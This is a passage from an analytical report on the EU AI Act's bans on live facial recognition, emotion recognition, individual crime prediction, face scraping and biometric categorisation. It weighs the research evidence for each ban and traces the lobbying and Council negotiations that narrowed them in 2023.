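In the same recital, legislators also relied on the chilling effect on protests, an argument that applies almost as well to recordings. Someone who passes an ordinary camera on the way to a protest cannot know whether the police will search the footage next week. Investigators can also use an archive to reconstruct where a person went over the previous several weeks, which a live system cannot do. The EDPB and EDPS raised this objection in their joint opinion, arguing that the intrusion does not always depend on whether identification happens in real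 time.

The boundary between live and later identification is also imprecise, because the Act treats identification "without significant delay" as live but does not specify how long a significant delay is. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short artificial delay. But if officers photograph a demonstration and run the pictures through a database an hour later, while it is still going on, most of the practical effects are the same as with live identification.

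Many searches of recordings affect far fewer people, which is a stronger reason for the distinction than any the recital gives. A detective who has a picture of a bank robber can compare that one face with a database of people the police already know, without identifying anyone else in the bank. This reason does not apply when police process every face in a recorded crowd, yet the Act classes both kinds of search as high-risk. Separating targeted from untargeted searches would have made more sense. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office proposed classing untargeted police use as an unacceptable risk, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*.

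Existing police practice probably also mattered. A 2021 report for the Greens/EFA group in Parliament found that police in 11 of the 27 member states already used facial recognition to search databases in criminal investigations, with seven more expected to follow. Live identification was still mostly at the trial stage. A ban on searching recordings would have taken away a tool that police already used in many of the countries whose governments had to approve the law.

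### Italy's law and the effect of the exceptions

Member states disagreed about how much live identification police should be allowed to use, and the final Act left part of that decision to them. EDRi had warned that the Council's exceptions could become a first step towards legalising a practice that EU law already forbade. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, requires biometric identification to be strictly necessary and authorised by law. By 2023 the EDPB was helping governments to write such laws. In guidelines covered by Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, it took a softer position than in 2021 but still called remote identification in public "highly undesirable".

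Italy has passed a law that uses the AI Act's exceptions. Legislative Decree 160/2026 took effect on 30 September 2026 and allows live identification with the approval of the judicial authorities, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The text that the government approved in August let police use the technology to prevent specific threats and to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. Under that text, an authorisation had to name the area and the people sought, and could last 15 days, with one 15-day extension.

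Reports differ on who gives that approval. Il Sole 24 Ore mentions only the public prosecutor, whereas il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports a double check by a prosecutor and a judge. In a 2021 case about telephone records from Estonia, the Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to the data. If a prosecutor alone could approve live identification, defendants could use that ruling to challenge the approval. However, Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, and the AI Act allows approval by a "judicial authority".

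In an earlier draft, the most disputed part of the Italian decree let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case someone committed a crime there. The government argued that this was not live identification, because police would compare the faces only after an offence. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority considered the definition of these places too broad and that a European Commission spokesperson reminded Italy of the ban. The government then changed this part of the decree, according to *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (Il Post, 2026). Il Giornale reports that the approved version rules out permanent biometric archives and requires police to delete images after seven days.

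Such a system could resemble those at Rome's Olympic stadium. According to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia, a company reportedly tested facial recognition there on 22,000 football fans in 2014 to find five people. A later system could compare a suspect's face with those of all the spectators after a crime. The interior ministry suspended the later system in 2025 after the data protection authority challenged its use, and IrpiMedia said the new decree might supply the missing legal basis.

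In 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Annex II lists none of these offences, so the law complies with the ban only if the identification counts as a search of recordings. Germany's data protection authorities have insisted that police need a specific legal basis for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT's role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*.

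More governments may follow Italy. According to a September 2026 study listed in *Publications and Data* by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, police in a growing number of member states use remote biometric identification or are considering it. The agency wanted a comprehensive legal basis, independent oversight and limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies to be in place before police use the technology. It did not call for a complete ban.

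## The four bans Parliament added

The Commission itself had proposed the ban on live facial recognition, and the negotiators argued mostly about its exceptions. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a position that added bans on emotion recognition, crime prediction, scraping face images and sorting people by biometric data. García Majado notes that the Council had only amended the existing bans.

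In 2021 the Commission thought lighter rules were enough. It classed predictions about individual offenders as high-risk, along with emotion recognition by police and border authorities. For most other emotion recognition, and for biometric categorisation, it mainly wanted people to be told about the system. It proposed nothing specific on scraping. All four of Parliament's bans became law, but the negotiators narrowed three of them considerably and kept Parliament's wording almost exactly only for the scraping ban.

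### Emotion recognition

Much emotion recognition software relies on the theory, made famous by the psychologist Paul Ekman, that people everywhere express a few basic emotions with the same facial movements. If a scowl means anger, software can detect anger by recognising scowls.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies to test this theory in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked whether people make the expected face when they feel an emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations (generalisability). People scowled when angry more often than chance would predict, but Barrett told The Verge that on average they did so less than 30% of the time, and that they often scowled when they weren't angry. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection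 Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) explains, software that tracks job applicants' faces might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning.

Suppose a call centre's software recognises every scowl and flags it as anger, and employees are angry in 50 of 1,000 recorded moments. If they scowl in 30% of the angry moments, the software catches 15 and misses 35. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 950, perhaps because they are concentrating, it raises about 48 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of its alerts are correct, even though it makes no mistakes in recognising scowls.

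Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a later study of how famous actors portray emotions. The study found that actors used different facial movements for the same emotion, and that similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion. This is evidence against the theory, but only indirect evidence against any product.

Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial emotion recognition products on 937 videos in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (2020). The products identified the correct emotion in 48% to 62% of cases and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue tested two products on photographs of professional basketball players, and both assigned more negative emotions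 to Black players than to white ones.

General-purpose models do better. *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions* (Nelson et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 roughly matched human raters on a standard set of photographs. But the photographs show actors making the faces that the theory prescribes, so a perfect score would prove that a model can recognise posed expressions without resolving the main doubt about emotion recognition.

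Parliament clearly drew on this research. In its recital, it listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of emotion recognition, and warned of abuse in policing, border management, workplaces and education. It proposed to ban the technology in all four settings. The final Act bans it only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons that Parliament had not proposed. The Commission had originally proposed tighter rules for police and border guards than for most employers, and the final Act reversed that order.

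As García Majado argues, doubts about reliability do not explain why the ban covers only two settings. They do not explain the exception either, because a detector too unreliable to judge a call centre worker's mood is hardly safe for deciding whether someone is calm enough to handle dangerous chemicals. The exception makes more sense if the main objection is to employers' power over their staff.

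The Commission reads the exception narrowly in its guidelines. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, but not to look for burnout or depression. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. The Commission also counts job interviews as part of the workplace. Exam software may track where students look, but not whether they are anxious. A supermarket may use cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and does not track its employees.

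Some large companies had already given up the technology. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw emotion detection from its face analysis service, partly because scientists disagreed about what an emotion is. Parliament's workplace ban therefore probably threatened less business than it would have a few years earlier.

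In 2026 the European Commission declined to extend the ban to migration, citing a lack of evidence, but it flagged the area for further consideration. It had looked for harm in a database of 3,791 AI incidents, among other places. The database is a poor place to find this kind of harm because its incidents come mostly from media reports. A traveller whom officers question for longer because of a low credibility score may never learn about the score, and the press is unlikely to report the case.

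Some evidence about the technology came from iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project in which researchers built a lie detector for border checks. An animated border guard interviewed travellers while software analysed their faces. In an early test on about 30 people, the system was roughly 75% accurate. When a reporter for The Intercept tried it in 2019 and answered truthfully, it classed four of 16 answers as false. Both tests were too small to establish how accurate the system was.

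### Predicting who will commit a crime

The best-studied system for predicting individual crime is COMPAS, which courts in parts of the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared its scores with the later records of more than 7,000 people in Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

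Both claims can be true at once. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Suppose police later rearrest 500 people in one group of 1,000 and 300 in another group of the same size. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group, it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who are not rearrested. In the second, it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of those who are not rearrested. The high-risk rules require providers to examine their data for bias, but cleaner data would not remove this conflict as long as the rates differ.

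COMPAS was also not very accurate. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that it was right about 65% of the time. Untrained volunteers who read a short description of each defendant did about as well, and so did a simple formula based on age and number of previous convictions.

Police have also made predictions about people who are not on trial. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied a Chicago police list of 426 people thought likely to be involved in gun violence. The list was supposed to help prevent shootings. The people on it were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

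Parliament wanted to ban systems that use profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour to assess the risk of offending or reoffending. Its ban covered administrative offences as well as crimes, and the recital mentioned fraud prediction. Parliament argued that such systems violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence.

The final Act bans predictions of crime only if a system bases them "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. García Majado thinks Parliament's ban was watered down, and that this was to be expected because several member states already used such tools. Systems that fall outside the ban for these reasons are high-risk when police use them.

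If adding one fact were enough to get around the word "solely", almost any tool could avoid the ban. The Commission therefore requires the additional information to be "real, substantial and meaningful". In its view, the ban covers a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. But it would let a judge use a tool based on criminal history, age group, income and employment when deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial. In that case there is already a specific accusation, and the judge makes the decision.

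The ban covers some systems that the Commission was willing to allow in 2021. Under the guidelines, a police tool that rates children as likely offenders partly because of their siblings, friends or parents is likely to be prohibited. Such a tool resembles the Amsterdam tool in the Commission's impact assessment.

Liberties still expected the ban to do little to limit predictive policing. It wanted an independent authority, such as a judge, to verify the "objective" facts police rely on. Dressel and Farid's result supports its pessimism, because if age and previous convictions provide most of the predictive power, a tool that ignores criminal records is probably among the least useful to police, and the ban mainly removes tools they could do without. The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 42 that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. That principle is still worthwhile,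 especially for innocent people with no record, who have the most to gain from it.

The ban does not cover predictions about places because they do not assess a particular person. The Commission's example is a system that rates parts of a city by the likelihood of burglary or knife crime, so that police can plan their patrols. But if police add an area's rating to someone's profile, the system counts as making a prediction about that person. Annex III does not list purely geographic predictions either, so the AI Act barely regulates them.

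The evidence for these systems is mixed. Liberties cites an analysis by the news outlet The Markup, which found that fewer than 1 in 200 of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had a financial interest in the software they tested, reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that software-guided patrols in Los Angeles reduced crime by about 7%. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac simulated a similar system using drug crime records from Oakland. The system would have sent police mainly to Black and low-income areas, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

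The legal distinction between people and places is coherent, because the presumption of innocence protects only people. But it does little for someone whom police stop more often because of where they live. Parliament's version probably would not have helped them either, since it also covered only systems that profiled people or assessed their characteristics or past behaviour.

### Scraping faces from the internet

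Clearview AI was already a well-known example of the scraping Parliament banned. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that the American company had copied more than three billion pictures from social media and other websites. A police officer can upload a photograph of a stranger to its software and receive matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. By 2024 its database held more than 30 billion images.

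European data protection authorities found that Clearview had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had no valid legal basis for processing people's biometric data, and it failed to respect their right to see or delete it.

| Country | Decision | Fine or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
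| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023, for ignoring the earlier order | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The fixed amounts come to almost 96 million euros. Clearview replied that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". By October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, there was still no sign that Clearview had paid any of these fines. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in 2025 that the data protection authority did have jurisdiction.

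Authorities had more success with users inside the EU. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about 250,000 euros, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation.

The Clearview cases are strong evidence that such scraping is harmful, but they do little to show a gap in the law. The Commission itself states in its guidelines that nobody could find a legal basis for it under EU data protection law. Most of what the ban adds is minor. The maximum fine is higher than the GDPR's, which is 20 million euros or 4% of turnover. A company that sells a scraping tool now breaks the law even if its customers do all the scraping. Regulators no longer have to examine the legal grounds that a company might claim.

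The ban is weaker than the GDPR in one respect. The GDPR can apply to a foreign company because it monitors people in the EU, which is how the authorities reached Clearview. The AI Act does not apply on that basis, so if Clearview really serves only customers outside the EU, the new ban probably does not cover it. Even where the ban applies, fines are no easier to collect from a company with no European assets.

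The ban covers only untargeted scraping, so police may search the internet for pictures of a particular suspect or a defined group of trafficking victims. They may not build a general database one group at a time, because the Commission looks at the end result. The ban does not cover voice recordings. It also does not cover face images that companies collect to train image generators, as long as nobody uses the collection to recognise people. Databases completed before February 2025 are exempt unless someone adds to them through untargeted scraping, although data protection law still applies.

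### Sorting people by their faces

Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups without necessarily identifying them. A billboard that shows different advertisements to men and women is a mild example. Parliament was more worried about software that supposedly detects characteristics people may want to hide.

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski used pictures from an American dating site. Their software was shown one picture of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, and it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For pictures of women, it was right 71% of the time. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

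These figures sound more impressive than they are, because the software only had to choose between two people, exactly one of whom was gay. Wang and Kosinski also simulated a search among 1,000 men, about 70 of them gay, using five pictures of each. Of the 100 men the software rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. That is far better than chance, but it would also have exposed 53 heterosexual men to suspicion.

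Critics disputed what the software had detected. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that grooming and camera angles could explain the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and showed that the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, about things such as makeup, hair and glasses, could identify the lesbian in a pair of women 70% of the time, nearly as often as the software did using photographs. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, found that software could still do better than chance with heavily blurred photographs, which also suggests that it was using more than the shape of the face.

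The research on political views has a similar weakness. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski used software to analyse pictures of more than a million people, and it told the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs. In a later study with 591 people, he and two colleagues removed many of the cues by taking standardised photographs of expressionless faces. The correlation between the software's estimates and people's actual views was only about 0.22, so the estimates accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in those views.

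The dispute about causes matters less to the people affected than to science, because a government that wants to find gay men could use the software whether it recognises a jawline or a style of beard. There is also evidence of interest in such sorting. In 2020 the research company IPVM published a document in which the Chinese company Huawei described testing software that could alert police when a camera recognised a Uyghur, a member of a persecuted minority.

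Parliament proposed to ban categorisation by any sensitive or protected characteristic, including gender, disability and migration status, except for approved therapies. The final Act covers only six kinds of characteristic, such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation. Software that infers a person's health from biometric data can still be sold as a high-risk system. The Commission says the ban covers deducing someone's race from their voice but not sorting people by skin colour. A company could therefore achieve much the same result as the banned practice by sorting people by skin colour instead.

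The ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. This helps developers, who may need to know the ethnic mix of their training pictures to check that their software works equally well for everyone. Legislators also excluded "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which a police force could read as permission to sort anyone by any characteristic. The recital gives a narrower example, sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, and the Commission treats the exception as covering work on lawfully acquired datasets, such as identifying victims in child abuse images. The narrower reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but the wording also allows the broader one.

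Parliament also called in its recitals for a ban on exporting prohibited systems, arguing that a practice unacceptable in the EU should be unacceptable elsewhere. The final Act has no such rule, and García Majado concludes that its scope excludes exports. A European company may therefore build software that sorts people by ethnicity and sell it to a foreign government, unless export controls or other laws prevent it.

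### If the technology improves

The arguments for these bans combine two objections that seem to conflict. One is that the technology does not work, which is part of the case against emotion recognition. The other is that it works too well, as with Clearview's database, which lets a stranger identify you from a snapshot. Critics of biometric categorisation raised both objections to the same software.

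This is consistent because errors and correct results can harm different people. In Wang and Kosinski's simulated search, a hostile government would wrongly suspect 53 men and correctly expose 47. With better software, it would suspect fewer heterosexual men and find more gay men, which might well increase the total harm.

Unreliability alone is a fairly weak reason for a ban. High-risk systems must already have an appropriate level of accuracy, so in theory a product that does not work should fail its assessment. A ban is still useful if the assessment is poor, for example because a provider tests its emotion detector only on actors, but better testing would also solve that problem. The case for the ban would also weaken as the technology improved, although improvement would be hard to establish for inner states such as emotions, because researchers mostly have to rely on what people report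 about their own feelings.

The workplace ban would survive such progress because legislators also cited the imbalance of power between employers and staff. An accurate detector would give managers a dependable record of who is bored, resentful or afraid, which employees could no longer dismiss as unreliable. The ban on crime prediction also rests partly on the principle that people should answer for what they have done, which applies however accurate the predictions are. Greater accuracy would probably make the most difference at the border, where opponents of emotion recognition would lose one of their best arguments and the authorities would gain a better reason to use it.

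| Ban | Evidence | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final text, 2024 | Close cousin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Facial movements are unreliable signs of emotion; products perform poorly on spontaneous expressions | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Emotion recognition of travellers or customers: high-risk |
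| Predicting individual crime | Modest accuracy; more false alarms for Black defendants in Florida | Banned if based on profiling, traits, location or past criminal behaviour; includes administrative offences | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits; criminal offences only | Police tools that also use facts linked to a crime: high-risk. Predictions about places: almost untouched |
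| Untargeted scraping of face images | Clearview's database; almost €96 million in EU fines and penalties, apparently unpaid | Banned for building or expanding face recognition databases | Almost identical | Searching recorded footage: high-risk. Scraping voices, or faces to train image generators: outside the ban |
| Biometric categorisation | Software beats chance at guessing sexual orientation and politics, but possibly from grooming and pose | Banned for all sensitive or protected characteristics, except in approved therapies | Banned for six listed kinds of characteristic, with exceptions for labelling datasets and for policing | Inferring other sensitive characteristics, such as health: high-risk |

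## Lobbying and the December 2023 negotiation

Parliament entered the final negotiations in June 2023 proposing broader bans than the ones it accepted six months later. According to a common account, technology companies spent those months fighting the duties for high-risk systems, while the main opponents of the bans were interior ministries that wanted AI for their police. Most of the evidence fits this account, but makers of security and biometric equipment also lobbied against particular bans.

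### Consultation answers

The 2020 consultation on the White Paper allows the broadest comparison of what different organisations wanted. Of its 1,216 responses, 505 came from identifiable organisations with a base in the EU, and about 40% of those were companies or business associations. Respondents rated the importance of six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and good training data, on a scale from 1 to 5. Businesses gave an average of about 4.2 and NGOs about 4.7. The gap was somewhat wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

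Companies therefore wanted less regulation than campaigners did, but still accepted quite a lot. These answers are weak evidence about the bans because the organisations chose to take part, they answered ten months before the Commission published its proposal, and the six requirements were meant for systems that would stay on the market. Many of the businesses had no opinion on facial recognition in public places, which suggests they had little at stake in that ban.

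### Lobby meetings

Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, searched more than 35,000 lobby meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded by January 2023 and found 1,012 about AI, with 551 different lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of these meetings and civil society organisations for about 13%. Google had the most, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, and EDRi had 11.

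Corporate Europe Observatory, which published that report and campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, repeated the count later in the year. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) found 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry and one in ten with civil society. Industry's share was larger at the Commission, where senior officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations.

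Most MEPs don't have to record their meetings. The duty applies only to the rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a law, and the shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups. Some of them complied only after Schyns contacted them. Assistants, who do much of the drafting, don't have to record their meetings. Neither do the diplomats in the Council, so the counts leave out the institution where the bans met most resistance. The researchers identified meetings by searching their titles for terms such as "AI", so the counts can't be used to tell whether a lobbyist talked about a ban, a high-risk duty or another law.

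The meeting counts give little support to the idea that industry meetings turned MEPs against the bans. The conservative European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew together held 61% of the recorded industry meetings and only 23% of those with civil society, yet they took opposite sides on the most disputed ban. Renew joined the social democrats and Greens in demanding a permanent ban on biometric recognition, without exceptions even for missing people or terrorist attacks, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*. The EPP wanted exceptions for the police. This is only a rough test, because the figures don't separate the two groups.

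### What the large technology companies asked for

Position papers are better evidence than meeting counts because they record what companies wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Google and Microsoft wrote to governments in September and October 2023, mainly about the rules for general-purpose models. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions, laid out like the document the negotiators were using.

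Other companies objected to the high-risk list. Uber complained that all AI used in employment would be high-risk, instead of each system being judged on its merits. Snap, which makes Snapchat, protested against classifying biometric categorisation as high-risk. The practice would soon be partly banned, but Snap was objecting to the requirements for high-risk systems. Spotify also had concerns about the high-risk categories.

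The software industry reacted similarly when Parliament's committees backed the bans in May 2023. *EU Nears Ban on Predictive Policing and Facial Recognition* (Macaulay, 2023) quotes the policy director of BSA, a software lobby group, who was worried about how the law divided responsibilities between companies and how it treated the models underlying many AI products. He did not mention the bans in the headline in the quoted remarks.

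The high-risk rules largely gave companies the self-assessment they had long asked for. Under the Commission's original proposal, every system on the list was automatically high-risk. Parliament would have let a provider notify the authorities that its system posed no significant risk. In the negotiations, the Commission then suggested conditions under which providers could decide this for themselves. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the suggestion a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's own legal service warned that it left companies too much room to decide. The negotiators still agreed to it in principle in late October 2023.

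All this supports the first half of the common account, at least for the largest companies. But Corporate Europe Observatory was investigating Big Tech, so it would have missed most of the firms that sell cameras and matching software to the police.

### Vendors that opposed particular bans

Those firms lobbied mostly through trade associations such as Eurosmart, which represents the European digital security industry. In November 2022, Eurosmart asked MEPs to reject four amendments that would have completely banned live facial recognition by police. Its *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) argued that EU countries have independent courts and strong checks on government, so the police were very unlikely to misuse the technology for mass surveillance. Hungary's 2025 law on facial recognition for petty offences is a fairly good counterexample.

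The association also proposed safeguards in place of a full ban. Police would have to justify the size of their watchlist, and the software would prevent them from adding more faces than that limit. The system would log every addition and removal, with a reason, and keep the logs for at least a year. Governments would report to the EU each year. The final Act requires an assessment, registration and notification, but no technical cap on the size of the watchlist. The cap was arguably the best of these ideas, because police would have found it harder to ignore than a reporting duty.

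Eurosmart also objected to two amendments that would have defined a remote biometric identification system as any system capable of identifying people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The Commission's definition covered systems whose purpose was to identify people at a distance. Many phones and computers can recognise a face or an iris, so the association expected nearly every such device to become high-risk. Its objection was self-interested but sound, and the final definition refers to purpose.

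By September 2023 Parliament had adopted its full ban, and Eurosmart (2023) asked for a return to the Commission's original text. It also wanted Parliament to drop its limits on searching recorded footage and its ban on exporting prohibited systems. It argued that an export ban would let suppliers with lower standards take over the foreign market and would need a different legal basis in the EU treaties, and that the EU already had rules on exporting surveillance technology. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* defended the export ban, arguing that it made no sense to forbid a product at home and allow its sale abroad when European companies had already supplied governments with technology used to oppress marginalised communities.

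The broadest attack on Parliament's list came in a letter to all the member governments on 16 October 2023. The Security Industry Association (2023), which represents more than 1,400 companies, wrote it together with two other trade bodies, one for security managers and one for the biometrics industry. They asked governments to support the Council's version of Article 5. Their main objections were:

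- **Live identification:** a ban that also covered private companies would affect boarding at airports, entry to stadiums, casinos that turn away registered problem gamblers, and tools that help blind people recognise friends.
- **Biometric categorisation:** the ban could stop websites from estimating children's ages and developers from checking other AI systems for bias.
- **Emotion recognition:** the wording might cover a camera that notices a drowsy driver, or software that detects shouting in an emergency.
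- **Recorded footage:** security staff could not search recordings after an accident, and police would often need a judge's approval before they had enough information to ask for one.

They added that Parliament had offered too little evidence for such far-reaching bans, whereas the Commission and the governments had done a "comprehensive risk analysis". The criticism of Parliament was partly fair, since the research on emotion recognition was strong but did not explain why Parliament chose each setting. But the Commission had described no systematic screening for the prohibitions, so the claim about its analysis was generous.

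At least one vendor also protested under its own name. Stefano Bargagni, founder of the Italian emotion recognition company MorphCast, said his firm faced "the threat of extinction", according to Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence Act restrictions mean make or break*. Some other emotion recognition start-ups welcomed Parliament's restrictions.

### What the governments wanted

The governments settled their common position on 6 December 2022, after months of seeking more exceptions for the police. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported that in September some governments wanted to allow live facial recognition for threats to critical infrastructure. The Council's text included that exception. Campaigners wanted a stricter law, and in December 2022, 163 organisations complained that it did too little about the harms of AI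 in migration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*.

The Council's position named no countries, but a later leak did. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, examined more than 100 documents from meetings of the 27 governments' ambassadors and spoke to people who had taken part in the negotiations. The investigation appeared on 22 January 2025, less than two weeks before the first bans took effect. The documents record the following positions:

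- **18 November 2022:** France's representative insists that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments support France at a later meeting.
- **October 2023:** Spain's ambassador calls predictive policing "an important tool". A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argue against banning it completely.
- **15 November 2023:** France warns that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the law does not allow wider use of the technologies.
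- **24 November 2023:** France writes that police must still be able to search for a violent extremist or terrorist suspect by a visible sign of religious or political belief, such as a badge.
- **Late November 2023:** France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary want a longer list of crimes for which police may use live facial recognition. Greece wants prisons and border areas explicitly excluded from any ban.
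- **29 November 2023:** Denmark says any ban on emotion recognition must be proportionate and apply only where there is a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia are also critical of extending it to the police.

The governments of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy had not replied to the journalists' questions by the time of publication. Maggiore and colleagues point out that France had been pursuing similar aims in public. In May 2023 its constitutional court approved a law allowing AI-powered video surveillance for the Paris Olympics, although the law excluded facial recognition.

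These documents are the best evidence for the second half of the common account. They record governments objecting to three of Parliament's four new bans, and to its full ban on live facial recognition, within weeks of the final deal. But ambassadors speak for a whole government, and the reported minutes do not show which ministry wrote their instructions. Interior ministries are the likely source, since the demands mostly concern police and borders. France's warning about companies moving abroad sounds more like the concern of an economics ministry or a company.

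Security officials had their own plans for AI. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes hundreds of pages of documents from EU institutions, agencies and working groups about using AI in policing, immigration and criminal justice.

The French document of 24 November may also have exaggerated what a ban would prevent. A badge is not biometric data, so a ban on biometric categorisation would arguably not have covered software that searched video for badges.

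### Parliament's compromise and the plenary vote

Two MEPs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, led Parliament's work and had to reconcile thousands of amendments. A majority for banning live facial recognition had formed by September 2022, but it was not secure. Shortly before the committee vote, Tudorache said he would hold his breath "until the last second", according to Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*.

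On 11 May 2023 the two responsible committees adopted the compromise by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. It contained the full ban on live identification in public and the four new bans.

The EPP tried to reopen the matter before the full Parliament voted. It wanted police to be allowed to use real-time remote biometric identification to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes, much as the Commission had proposed. "We want law enforcement to use real-time remote biometric identification," the group wrote in a Twitter post cited in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024). Parliament rejected the group's amendments on 14 June and then adopted the whole text with 499 votes in favour.

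A statement on EUbusiness credited the result to years of work by 80 organisations in the Reclaim Your Face campaign and said that it put the ban in a strong position for the coming negotiations. This was too optimistic, because many of the 499 were EPP members who supported the law as a whole but had just lost the vote on police exceptions. On those exceptions, the EPP, Parliament's largest group, agreed with the governments that Parliament was about to negotiate with.

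### From June to December 2023

Negotiators from the three institutions met several times between June and October without settling the bans. By November, Parliament was considering limited police use of live facial recognition in return for concessions elsewhere. An open letter from civil society organisations to the governments is dated 29 November, the day the ambassadors discussed emotion recognition. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) asked the governments to effectively regulate the use of AI by police, migration and national security authorities.

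The last round began on the afternoon of 6 December. The negotiators met for about 22 hours, resumed on the morning of 8 December and reached agreement around midnight. Spain, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, negotiated for the governments. It wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024, in which it expected the far right to gain seats, and before Hungary took over the presidency that July.

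There is no public record of what the negotiators said. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators began discussing the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night spent on other subjects. The official also recalled securing agreement that "every product would be authorised by an independent national authority". The final Act does not provide for that. A court or independent authority must approve police uses of live identification, but most high-risk systems need no outside approval. Either the official remembered the deal too favourably or the quotation lacks context, so the account of the timing deserves some caution too.

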